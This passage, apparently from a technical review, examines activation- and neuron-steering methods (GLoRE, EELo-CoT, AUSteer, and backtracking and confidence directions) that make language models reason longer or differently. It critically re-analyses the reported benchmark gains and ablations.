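$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(l_i) - R(s_i)\big)$$

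When the model gets a new problem, GLoRE adds $p$ to the hidden state $h_{\text{first}}$ of the first token at a middle layer, and then rescales the result to its original length:

$$h_{\text{first}} \leftarrow \big(h_{\text{first}} + \lambda_p\, p\big)\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{first}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{first}} + \lambda_p\, p\rVert}, \qquad \lambda_p = 0.1$$

Because of the rescaling, only the direction of the hidden state changes. If $p$ were as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it, a strength of 0.1 would turn the hidden state by about 6 degrees. By contrast, Højer and colleagues got their best result on GSM8K by adding a vector more than twice as long as a typical hidden state.

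Tang and colleagues chose the first token because every later token can attend to it, so $p$ influences the output through the stored keys and values, not by adding the same bias to the logits at every step. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that one early position can affect a whole trace. It took the beginning of an existing reasoning trace and replaced only the first token. A first token that usually begins longer traces made the rest of the reasoning longer, and the effect shrank considerably when later tokens were prevented from attending to that token. However, this experiment changed a word in the model's output, while GLoRE changes a hidden state.

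The second vector comes from a memory of ordinary traces for each subject. Every entry has a key, which is the hidden state after the question alone, and a value, which is the hidden state after the question and its ordinary solution. For a new question, GLoRE computes the hidden state after the question, finds the eight keys with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averages their values into a vector $d$. It adds $d$ at the last token position, where it can affect the next token directly, with the same rescaling:

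$$h_{\text{last}} \leftarrow \big(h_{\text{last}} + \lambda_d\, d\big)\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{last}} + \lambda_d\, d\rVert}, \qquad \lambda_d = 0.1$$

The vector $d$ is an average of hidden states at the end of worked solutions, not a difference like $p$, so it contains everything these states have in common, including the subject, the layout and the fact that a solution has just ended.

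GLoRE requires no training or extra prompt text, but it needs example traces and access to the hidden states. *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* describes an alternative that amplifies a few activations by amounts that vary during the answer.

### Results in problems solved

Tang and colleagues tested GLoRE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with supervised fine-tuning on 100 long traces from each of the four subjects. On the unweighted average of three mathematics tests, Qwen scored 44.5% with the prompt alone, 52.7% with fine-tuning and 54.3% with GLoRE. Llama scored 27.2%, 32.8% and 34.4%, respectively. On GPQA Diamond, GLoRE raised Qwen from 30.8% to 36.4% and Llama from 20.2% to 30.3%.

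The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved.

| Test | Questions | Qwen, prompt only | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, GLoRE | Llama, prompt only | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, GLoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 364 | 374 | 381 | 241 | 251 | 258 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 19 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 61 | 70 | 72 | 40 | 58 | 60 |

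The 13.3-point gain on AIME means that each model solves four more problems. The unweighted average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, which makes the overall improvement look large. If we pool all 570 mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy rises from 67.9% to 72.5%, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 9.8. With both models, GLoRE solves eight more mathematics problems than fine-tuning, seven from MATH-500 and one from AIME.

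All the scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests a single run per test. Single AIME runs are noisy enough that four extra problems could be chance. The 17 extra problems solved on MATH-500 are better evidence, and the improvement of both models on every test adds support. But the researchers also tried different values of $\lambda_p$, $\lambda_d$ and the number of retrieved traces on MATH-500, so the best settings are partly fitted to the same questions used for the reported scores.

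Before steering, Llama scored 20.2% on GPQA, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It may often have failed to finish or to give its answer in the expected form. If so, part of the gain of 20 questions could come from clearer answers rather than better scientific reasoning.

The comparison with fine-tuning is encouraging for GLoRE, because the fine-tuned models were trained on long traces in all four subjects, while GLoRE used long traces only in mathematics. Still, 400 examples is a small training set, and one fine-tuning run is weak evidence of what more data or better settings would achieve. Adding long worked examples to the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.8% to 69.8% on MATH-500 and from 30.8% to 26.8% on GPQA.

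### Whether each subject needs its own traces

Tang and colleagues argue that long reasoning combines a general pattern, which transfers between subjects, with information about the subject. If so, one could collect long traces, which are harder to collect, only in mathematics and use ordinary traces in other subjects. They tested this by removing or replacing each of the two vectors. The table again gives problems solved.

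| Version | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 364 | 241 | 61 | 40 |
| Long-reasoning vector only | 371 | 253 | 64 | 53 |
| Memory only | 367 | 249 | 67 | 51 |
| Both (GLoRE) | 381 | 258 | 72 | 60 |
| Both, with the plain average of long traces as the first vector | 377 | 256 | 70 | 60 |
| Both, with long traces in the memory | 382 | 258 | 75 | 59 |

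Qwen solved only three more GPQA questions with the long-reasoning vector alone than with the prompt, and six more with the memory of ordinary traces alone. So most of the evidence that long reasoning transfers from mathematics to science comes from Llama, where the vector raised the number of correct answers by 13 from a baseline below chance. Both models did better with the vector and the memory combined than with either alone, but by at most nine questions on GPQA, again apparently in single runs.

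Putting long traces into the memory made little difference. Qwen answered three more GPQA questions correctly, and Llama answered one fewer. This supports the claim that ordinary traces are good enough for the second vector. It is less clear that the traces have to come from the same subject as the question. The ablations don't test this directly, for example by using a memory of mathematics solutions for chemistry questions. Retrieving too many traces lowered accuracy on MATH-500, which suggests that similarity to the question matters, but a result from mathematics alone can't show whether a physics question needs physics traces.

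The benefit also differed between subjects. Of the 11 extra GPQA questions that Qwen solved, seven were in physics, three in chemistry and one in biology. Fine-tuning solved 10 of the 19 biology questions and GLoRE solved eight, although a difference of two questions means little.

The ablations also raise doubts about whether the contrast is needed. When the plain average of the long traces replaced the difference $p$, Qwen solved four fewer problems on MATH-500 and two fewer on GPQA, while Llama solved two fewer on MATH-500 and the same number on GPQA. The average of the ordinary traces was hardly better than no vector at all. Long traces therefore seem to contribute something that ordinary ones don't, but subtracting the ordinary ones may not be essential.

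The positions of the vectors also made little difference. When Tang and colleagues swapped them, adding $p$ at the last token and $d$ at the first, Qwen solved 379 problems on MATH-500 instead of 381, and 71 on GPQA instead of 72. With both vectors at the first token, it solved 372 and 71. These results give little support to the idea that the long-reasoning vector must be added where all later tokens can attend to it.

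### What clusters of traces can show

Before designing GLoRE, Tang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of each long and each ordinary trace. They plotted these states in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The two kinds of trace formed separate clusters, most clearly in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that language models encode long reasoning as a separate, general capability.

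The clusters only show that the model's hidden states differ after it has read the two kinds of text. Each pair of traces answers the same question, which rules out the topic as the explanation. But a long trace contains over six times as many tokens as a short one, probably uses "wait" and "alternatively" more often, and may end differently. Any of these differences could separate the clusters. Another model wrote the traces, and a model's hidden states could differ between two styles of reasoning even if it could not produce both.

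They also infer from the plots that long and ordinary traces differ in a similar way in every subject, and that physics traces are more spread out than mathematics traces, which they take as a sign that physics needs information of its own. But t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve the distances and directions between clusters, or how spread out each cluster is. One could check the first inference by computing $p$ separately for each subject and measuring the cosine similarities between the results in the original space.

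Sahoo and colleagues show that clean clusters can be misleading. They took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three different datasets, and a linear classifier identified the type from Qwen3-14B's hidden states with 100% accuracy. When they removed from the hidden states everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance. Since each type came from its own dataset, this step would have erased any average difference between the types, including a real difference in reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the clusters were not evidence of separate types of reasoning, but not that format caused them.

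Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for GLoRE's results. *ThinkEdit* (2025) used almost the same method, subtracting the average hidden states of traces under 100 tokens from those of traces over 1,000 tokens, and called the result a "reasoning-length direction". *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov et al., 2026) found that a linear function of the hidden states can estimate how many tokens a model still has to write. Adding this function's direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made GSM8K answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. GLoRE's vector comes from the ends of traces, where nothing remains to be written in either set, so it can't simply be this direction. But the experiment shows that steering can lengthen an answer with a direction not derived from examples of careful reasoning.

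*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that follow the same plan but differ in length. In models without reasoning training, extra length barely changed accuracy on MATH-500 (0.004, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.023), though it helped some of these models on GSM8K. Steps that check a result were more common in the better traces, while restating and elaborating made no difference. So if GLoRE's gain on MATH-500 is real, wordiness alone is unlikely to explain it.

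He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to try to separate reasoning from its outward form. They found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that became more active when they prompted the model to reason. When they prompted it to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Therefore" but do no calculations, the feature was less active than under direct prompting. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features lowered step-by-step accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. The drop in accuracy therefore didn't come from shorter answers, though suppressing so many features might have damaged the model in other ways.

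Tang and colleagues don't run a comparable test on GLoRE. They report that GLoRE makes Qwen's answers longer, and give an example in which the steered model introduces intermediate variables and avoids an algebra mistake. They don't count how often the steered models check their results or backtrack, so the extra text could be a more detailed version of an ordinary solution.

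## Experiments that amplify a few neurons

Neuron amplification multiplies the values of only a few feed-forward neurons, so it is more selective than GLoRE, which adds a vector that can change every number in a hidden state. Earlier researchers had made models less toxic by raising the values of neurons linked to non-toxic language. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) asked whether amplifying neurons could also control reasoning. They expected this to be harder because toxic text can often be recognized by keywords, while reasoning is more abstract.

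*Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EELo-CoT, a method that amplifies neurons to elicit long reasoning. EELo-CoT also inserts the word "wait" into the model's text, so it combines steering with text intervention.

### How EELo-CoT chooses neurons

Zhao and colleagues gave 2,000 problems from the MATH training set to a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After filtering the answers, they had 160 pairs, each with a positive and a negative answer to the same question. Positive answers were correct, had more than 1,000 tokens and contained phrases such as "let me double check", while negative answers were wrong, had fewer than 1,000 tokens and contained no such phrases. They ran the model they wanted to steer over both answers in each pair, recorded the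 value of every feed-forward neuron, and selected the 150 neurons with the largest average difference between positive and negative answers.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, which have 28 layers, hardly any neurons before layer 18 differed by more than 4, and over half of those that did were in the last layer. This limits what amplification can do. If a last-layer neuron has value $n_u$ and output vector $w_u$, multiplying its value by $m$ changes the logits by

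$$(m-1)\,n_u\,W w_u$$

if we again ignore the rescaling. The size of this change depends on the text through $n_u$, but its direction in logit space is fixed. Like last-layer steering, amplifying a last-layer neuron can therefore only favour certain words, although it can do so at particular moments. The selected neurons in earlier layers could do more, but Zhao and colleagues don't test the two groups separately.

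The concentration in the last layer might partly be an artefact. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, point out that activations tend to grow with depth, so a fixed threshold favours later layers. Yiru Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, avoided this problem by selecting neurons according to the ratio of their average values on good and bad reasoning. They still found more of these neurons in the last layer than in any other.

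### The amplification rule

Zhao and colleagues tracked the neuron with the largest difference while the models processed a few problems. In the base model it was mostly near zero, rose sharply around "wait" and then declined. It changed little around "the" or the digit "1". In the R1 distillation, the spikes were similar in size and mostly in the same places, which suggested that the base model already had the relevant neurons. EELo-CoT exaggerates this natural pattern. For a neuron with value $A$, $t$ tokens after "wait", the new value is

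$$A' = A\,(1 + \alpha f(t)), \qquad f(t) = a - b\log(t + c)$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted coefficients are $a = 0.17$, $b = 0.033$ and $c = -0.997$. The experiments used an "amplification factor" of 4. If this factor is $\alpha$ and the logarithm is natural, the multipliers are as follows.

| Tokens after "wait" | $f(t)$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 1.39 |
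| 50 | 0.042 | 1.17 |

The first value is high because $t + c$ is only 0.003 there, and the logarithm of such a small number is strongly negative. The curve then falls slowly, and the multiplier would reach 1 only after about 174 tokens.

The base model rarely writes "wait" on its own, so a program inserts it. If a sentence contains at least five digits, the program adds "wait" to the start of the next one. It then inserts nothing for four sentences, to keep the model from rechecking its work repeatedly. A sentence with that many digits probably contains a calculation, but the rule can't detect whether the calculation is wrong.

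Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method by asking how many divisors 196 has. Without steering, the model correctly factorises $196 = 2^2 \times 7^2$ and gives the formula, but stops before the final multiplication. With EELo-CoT, it writes "Wait, I see the mistake here", repeats the same factorisation and then reaches the correct answer, 9. The earlier working contained no mistake, so the intervention helped by getting the model to finish its solution.

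### What each part contributes

The ablation for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 separates the effect of the inserted word from that of the amplification. An answer counts as reflective if it contains a phrase from a list that includes "wait".

| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved | Reflective answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69.2% | 346 | 10.2% | 328 |
| Forced "wait" alone | 66.0% | 330 | 47.8% | 377 |
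| Constant amplification alone | 69.2% | 346 | 11.4% | 329 |
| Forced "wait" and constant amplification | 66.4% | 332 | 45.4% | 385 |
| EELo-CoT | 72.0% | 360 | 49.4% | 369 |

Nearly all of the increase in reflective answers comes from the inserted text. Because the method inserts a word that counts as reflection, this measure is poor evidence that the model reflects more. The model also solves 16 fewer problems when forcing "wait" is used alone.

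With amplification that fades after "wait", EELo-CoT solves 28 more problems than the version with forced "wait" and constant amplification. The strength of the amplification may matter as well as its timing. Zhao and colleagues don't give the constant factor for this comparison, but in an earlier test they used factors of 1.2 to 1.6 and reported that larger ones made generation unstable. EELo-CoT reaches 2.45 just after "wait".

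That earlier test, in which constant amplification with forced "wait" raised accuracy on the MATH test set, conflicts with the later ablation. In the ablation, the same combination lowered MATH-500 accuracy in all four models that Zhao and colleagues tried it on, for example from 9.8% to 3.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier test used 200 neurons instead of 150, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

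EELo-CoT's answers are only about 12% longer than the unsteered ones, so for this model the method mostly adds a few sentences of reconsideration to a short solution. It doesn't produce a long chain of thought like those in the positive examples, which all had more than 1,000 tokens.

### Other models and benchmarks

All the models in these tests are base models. The table gives the number of problems solved before and after EELo-CoT.

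| Model | MATH-500 (500) | AMC23 (40) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 154 → 156 | 5 → 8 | 53 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 → 93 | – | 45 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 139 → 156 | – | 54 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 346 → 360 | 18 → 23 | 60 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 340 → 380 | 26 → 26 | 67 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 18 → 25 | 76 → 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 → 59 | – | 58 → 61 |

Accuracy never fell, but several gains were tiny. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the same number of AMC23 problems even though the share of reflective answers rose from 60% to 95%. Qwen2-7B solved only two more MATH-500 problems while its share of reflective answers rose from 3% to 65%. It also solved three more AMC23 problems, but this isn't evidence that the fading schedule helps, since forcing "wait" with constant amplification gave the same score.

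The scores again seem to come from single runs. The best evidence is that steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 40 more MATH-500 problems and that nearly every other comparison also showed a gain. The AMC23 result for the 32-billion-parameter model is less convincing, because without steering it scored the same as a model less than a quarter of its size. As with GLoRE's gain on GPQA, part of the improvement may come from clearer answers.

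### What the neurons might represent

The positive and negative examples come from different models and differ in length, reflective wording and correctness. The neurons could respond to any of these differences, although the poster for the work describes the contrast simply as good against bad chains of thought. The spike after "wait" could also come from a neuron that only detects that word. Zhao and colleagues compared "wait" only with "the" and "1", not with words such as "but" or "however", which can also introduce a change of direction.

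Results from layer-level steering suggest that reflection doesn't depend on one word. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) repeated its steering analysis around "Hmm" instead of "Wait" in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and got closely matching results. But it didn't test EELo-CoT's neurons.

Yiru Tang and colleagues removed some of the confounds. They sampled several solutions per problem, sorted them by correctness, and checked by hand for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. They then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 1.1 and inserted no text. Average accuracy on MATH rose by 1.9 to 2.5 points in five instruction-tuned models, for example from 47.7% to 50.1% in Llama-3.2-3B. Amplifying the same number of random neurons gave 47.4%. This is better evidence than EELo-CoT provides that amplification alone can help, although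 the effect is small. They also set the selected neurons to zero, which destroyed the model's ability to solve problems, while zeroing random neurons did little harm. But zeroing neurons that the model needs for any coherent text would have the same result.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Its method, AdaRAS, finds neurons whose average value is positive in one group and negative in the other, and selects the 50 with the largest differences. It adds a fixed amount to each neuron's value instead of multiplying it. AdaRAS steers only when a classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

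In Qwen3-1.7B, which already has reasoning training, AdaRAS raised the number of problems solved from 11 to 14 out of 23 on AIME 2024 and from 9 to 12 out of 22 on AIME 2025. Steering random neurons lowered the scores to 8 and 6. The steered answers weren't consistently longer, so length doesn't explain the gains. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, seemed to gain 9 and 14 points in single runs that always chose the most likely token. But when Dong and colleagues averaged over four sampled runs of that model, its score rose only from 60.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2024 and from 75.0% to 76.1% on AIME 2025, differences well within the noise.

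Even a clean contrast between right and wrong answers would not show how the neurons help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) argues that if steering improves correctness by changing behaviour, optimising a direction for correctness alone should also produce those changes.

### Why instruction-tuned models respond differently

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the neuron that spiked in the base model stayed close to zero almost throughout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on many short answers made it inactive. This would be a serious obstacle for EELo-CoT, because amplifying a neuron whose value is near zero hardly changes it.

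The evidence comes from one neuron and a few problems. If each model generated its own answer, the neuron may have had low activation in the instruction-tuned model only because that model seldom produced "wait". However, the spikes in the other two models were mostly in the same places, which suggests that all three were given the same text, in which case the difference would lie in the model. Either way, Yiru Tang and colleagues found gains in instruction-tuned models, which shows that other neurons can still be worth amplifying.

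Training can apparently restore the pattern. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 reasoning examples, using LoRA in the first 63 layers and a small module that learned when to amplify 100 neurons in the last layer. Afterwards, the activations of these neurons rose and fell around "wait" much as in the R1 distillation. The model scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 91.6% for both full fine-tuning and a larger LoRA, but beat the larger LoRA on AMC23 and GPQA. These scores are weak evidence for the amplification module, because it has only about 512,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of those trained, and LoRA may account for almost all of the effect of training.

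Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, also argue that amplification can only strengthen what a model already has. They tested it on 12 tasks in GPT-2 models. When the right next token started with a probability below 0.07, amplification raised that probability by 28% of its starting value on average, but the increase was rarely more than 7% for starting probabilities above 0.10. Low starting values leave more room for relative increases, since a probability of 0.5 can at most double. On the arithmetic tasks, the right token's probability started between 0.003 and 0.026, so even a 70% increase would leave it below 0.05.

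### Scaling individual dimensions

AUSteer, the method of Feng and colleagues, can scale single numbers inside attention blocks as well as feed-forward blocks. It starts from the fact that multiplying a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ is the same as adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one number:

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i W_{:,i}$$

Changing $x_i$ therefore changes how much of one fixed column the block adds. To find useful dimensions, AUSteer runs the model on up to 1,000 pairs that consist of a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one. It counts how often $x_i$ is higher for the right answer, and how often it is lower. If $r_i$ is the larger of these two shares, AUSteer selects at most 100 dimensions with the highest $r_i$ and changes them to

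$$\hat{x}_i = x_i\,(1 \pm \alpha r_i)$$

The sign is plus if the value is usually higher for right answers and minus if it is usually lower. Counting directions makes layers comparable even if their activations differ in size. Feng and colleagues chose strengths $\alpha$ from 8 to 100 for arithmetic. With $\alpha = 8$ and $r_i = 0.9$, the multiplier is 8.2 for a promoted dimension and −6.2 for a suppressed one. The negative multiplier reverses the activation's sign, which contradicts their statement that the scaling preserves it.

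The attention version of AUSteer raised Qwen3-8B's score on two sets of short word problems, from 206 to 229 out of 300 on SVAMP and from 300 to 324 out of 355 on MAWPS. Ordinary contrastive steering reached 215 on SVAMP and 314 on MAWPS. With AUSteer, Llama-2-7B solved at most five more SVAMP problems than it did without steering. On SVAMP, the model is prompted to give only the final number, so that test involves no written reasoning.

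Steering only a few dimensions seems important. On COPA, a commonsense test with two possible answers, steering at most 100 dimensions raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%. With 500 dimensions, accuracy was 73.2%, and with 1,000 the benefit disappeared. Feng and colleagues explain this by the tokens that each dimension favours. In one attention head, scaling a single dimension made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 70.5% to 74.5%. A model that answers "no" too often would improve this way without reasoning any better.

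## Experiments that turn single behaviours up or down in reasoning models

GLoRE and EELo-CoT try to make ordinary models reason at length. Reasoning-trained models already do, so researchers can compare passages within their traces to look for an activation direction that corresponds to a single behaviour, such as backtracking. Steering with such a direction could increase checking where it helps and reduce it where it only wastes tokens.

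### Extracting a direction for each behaviour

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories, from probability to lateral thinking, and had each model reason about each task for up to 1,000 tokens. They then used GPT-4o to split the reasoning traces into passages and give each passage one of six labels: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking (dropping the current approach for another).

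Venhoff and colleagues first checked which behaviours distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. On 100 tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Restating and deduction were about equally common in both groups, so the researchers didn't try to steer those two behaviours.

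For every other behaviour $c$, the contrastive direction $u_l^c$ at layer $l$ is the average hidden state in passages with that label, minus the average over all the text. The first average covers up to ten tokens of each passage and the token just before it, where the model's change of course is presumably determined. Each vector is then scaled to the length of the average hidden state at its layer.

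To choose the layer, they could have added each vector at every layer and rerun the model each time. They used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching, which multiplies the vector by a gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx u_l^c \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l}$$

$L$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change. They averaged its absolute value over all passages with the label and took the layer with the highest score, skipping early layers where the vectors resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. This gave layer 12 for the 8-billion-parameter model, layers 15 to 18 for the smallest and 24 or 29 for the largest. A high score means that the vector strongly affects the next token at that layer, but because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the effect is the intended one.

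In a separate test on 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as the matching behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it, in all three models. Asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the 14-billion-parameter model normally recalls that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts. With the vector for adding knowledge, it also names the four suits and explains what a combination is. Most of the vectors pointed in fairly different directions, though those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar.

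Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared, not whether the answers were right. GPT-4o labelled both the passages used to compute the vectors and the steered output. They acknowledge that it sometimes labelled behaviours that weren't there and missed others, and the stability of such labels is a separate problem. If GPT-4o tends to label anything that starts with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that merely makes "Wait" more likely would appear to increase backtracking.

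### Whether the vector only favours "wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this explanation in the R1 distillation of Llama-3.1-8B. The first of their two changes to the recipe was to take hidden states from before the model starts to backtrack, so that "wait" no longer contributes to the positive examples. The best window was 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

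Second, they computed the vector from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, by running it over the reasoning model's traces and subtracting its average hidden states in the same way. At layer 10, where steering worked best, this vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's own vector. Adding it to the reasoning model raised the share of the words "wait" and "hmm" in the output about as much as adding the model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

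They then applied the logit lens, averaging the logits that a vector gives to all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base-derived vector from layer 10 didn't noticeably favour these tokens. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

Ward and colleagues found that the layer-10 vector that causes backtracking does not favour "wait" under the logit lens, and that vectors that favour "wait" more steer worse. The vector therefore cannot work simply by travelling up the residual stream to the unembedding, and most of its effect must come from how the later blocks respond to it. Since the same vector does not cause backtracking in the base model, fine-tuning has probably changed that response.

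This rules out the simplest kind of word bias, but a less direct kind remains possible. The later blocks might turn the layer-10 vector into a boost for "wait" that is roughly the same in every context. Sinii and colleagues similarly found that early vectors have a large common effect near the output. The measure of success can't exclude this because it counts "wait" and "hmm". The base model's lack of response is also ambiguous. If its logit for "wait" starts very low, a push large enough to affect the reasoning model could still leave the word rare in the base model.

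The direction also doesn't control backtracking by itself. In ordinary traces, the hidden states often point along it when the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes don't when it does. Steering with the vector induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though much less so than the vector did. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. These results come from a single reasoning model.

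A direction computed from text unrelated to backtracking gives better evidence against word bias. For *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a rule it doesn't know, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only +1 or −1. Jiang and colleagues used the first paragraph after the assistant had worked out the rule. To get the direction, they averaged Qwen3-8B's hidden states after the token that satisfies the rule and subtracted the average before it. The direction should represent something like "this is going well".

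In AIME traces, the hidden states moved away from this direction just before phrases like "Wait" or "Actually". Subtracting the direction at layer 21 made more traces backtrack, and adding it made fewer backtrack. The logit lens linked the direction to Chinese words for "go further" and "bonus points". Adding the direction also made the model write shorter programs with fewer comments, which a bias towards or against "Wait" wouldn't explain. Backtracking may therefore depend partly on a more general estimate of whether the current attempt is working.

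### Confidence and commitment

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested a similar idea where it matters most for length, at answer proposals, which are sentences in which a model reaches an answer and could stop. In 84 to 89% of traces from Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3-32B and the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer between five and nine times on average.

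They computed a confidence direction and a commitment direction. After each proposal, they appended a request for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. The confidence direction is the average hidden state for 100 proposals with high ratings minus the average for 100 with low ratings. The commitment direction is the average hidden state at final proposals, after which the model stops, minus the average at earlier ones.

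In the layers where steering with confidence worked best, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.01 in magnitude, so these two are close to perpendicular. Yet adding either one at the end of a proposal made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The table gives the change in probability, in percentage points.

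| Model | Confidence subtracted | Confidence added | Commitment subtracted | Commitment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +36 | −22 | +26 | −30 |
| Qwen3-32B | +42 | −22 | +40 | −24 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 | −34 | +43 | −38 |

Going from subtracting to adding the confidence direction moved the stated confidence rating by 4.3 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 points for the commitment direction.

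Perpendicular vectors can still share a direct word bias. For example, both could have a component along the unembedding row for "Wait", with their other components offsetting this overlap. Logit lens results make a word bias unlikely for the confidence direction, at least in Olmo, where it favours "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. The commitment direction looks much more like a word bias. Its negative end favours "However" and "But", and in Olmo its positive end favours the start of the tag that closes the reasoning. A direction that seems to represent a judgement and one that seems to promote a few words had nearly the same effect on the next token, so next-token probabilities alone aren't enough to distinguish the two kinds of steering.

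The probabilities of backtracking words are also an imperfect guide to whether a model stops reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared steering one token with inserting a sentence in which the model confidently restates its answer. Steering reduced the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71%, while the inserted sentence reduced it by only 3 to 31%. But the sentence more often got the models to end their reasoning within the next 128 tokens.

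Adding the confidence direction at every token after an earlier proposal shortened the remaining reasoning by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the reasoning by 2,511 tokens and led to almost five more proposals. Accuracy changed little at the selected strengths. So the model can check its answer several more or fewer times and mostly end up with the same one, which fits the finding that it rarely changes its answer.

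It is less certain that the models normally rely on this direction. In Olmo and Qwen3, hidden states at final proposals lay further along it than those at earlier proposals. The R1 distillation showed no such correlation, although steering worked on it too.

### Choosing a strategy with sparse autoencoders

A model can respond to a doubtful step by backtracking, rereading the problem or trying a different method, and a contrastive direction may mix several of these strategies. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of Qwen3-8B and of the R1 distillation of Llama-8B. Each autoencoder has 65,536 learned directions, or features, and rebuilds any hidden state from 50 of them.

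Their method finds a feature for each strategy in two steps. It first applies the unembedding to all features and keeps those whose ten most favoured tokens include at least two of the strategy's keywords. This step discards over 99% of the features. It then steers 50 traces with each remaining feature, and GPT-4o judges whether the next 512 tokens show the strategy more clearly than without steering. The method selects the feature with the highest success rate.

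Fang and colleagues tested five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. Three language models voted on whether steering had worked. The table shows the average success rate over both tested models and all five strategies, on 200 traces per benchmark.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the logits of keywords | 41% | 49% |
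| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
| Contrastive direction | 62% | 72% |
| Autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

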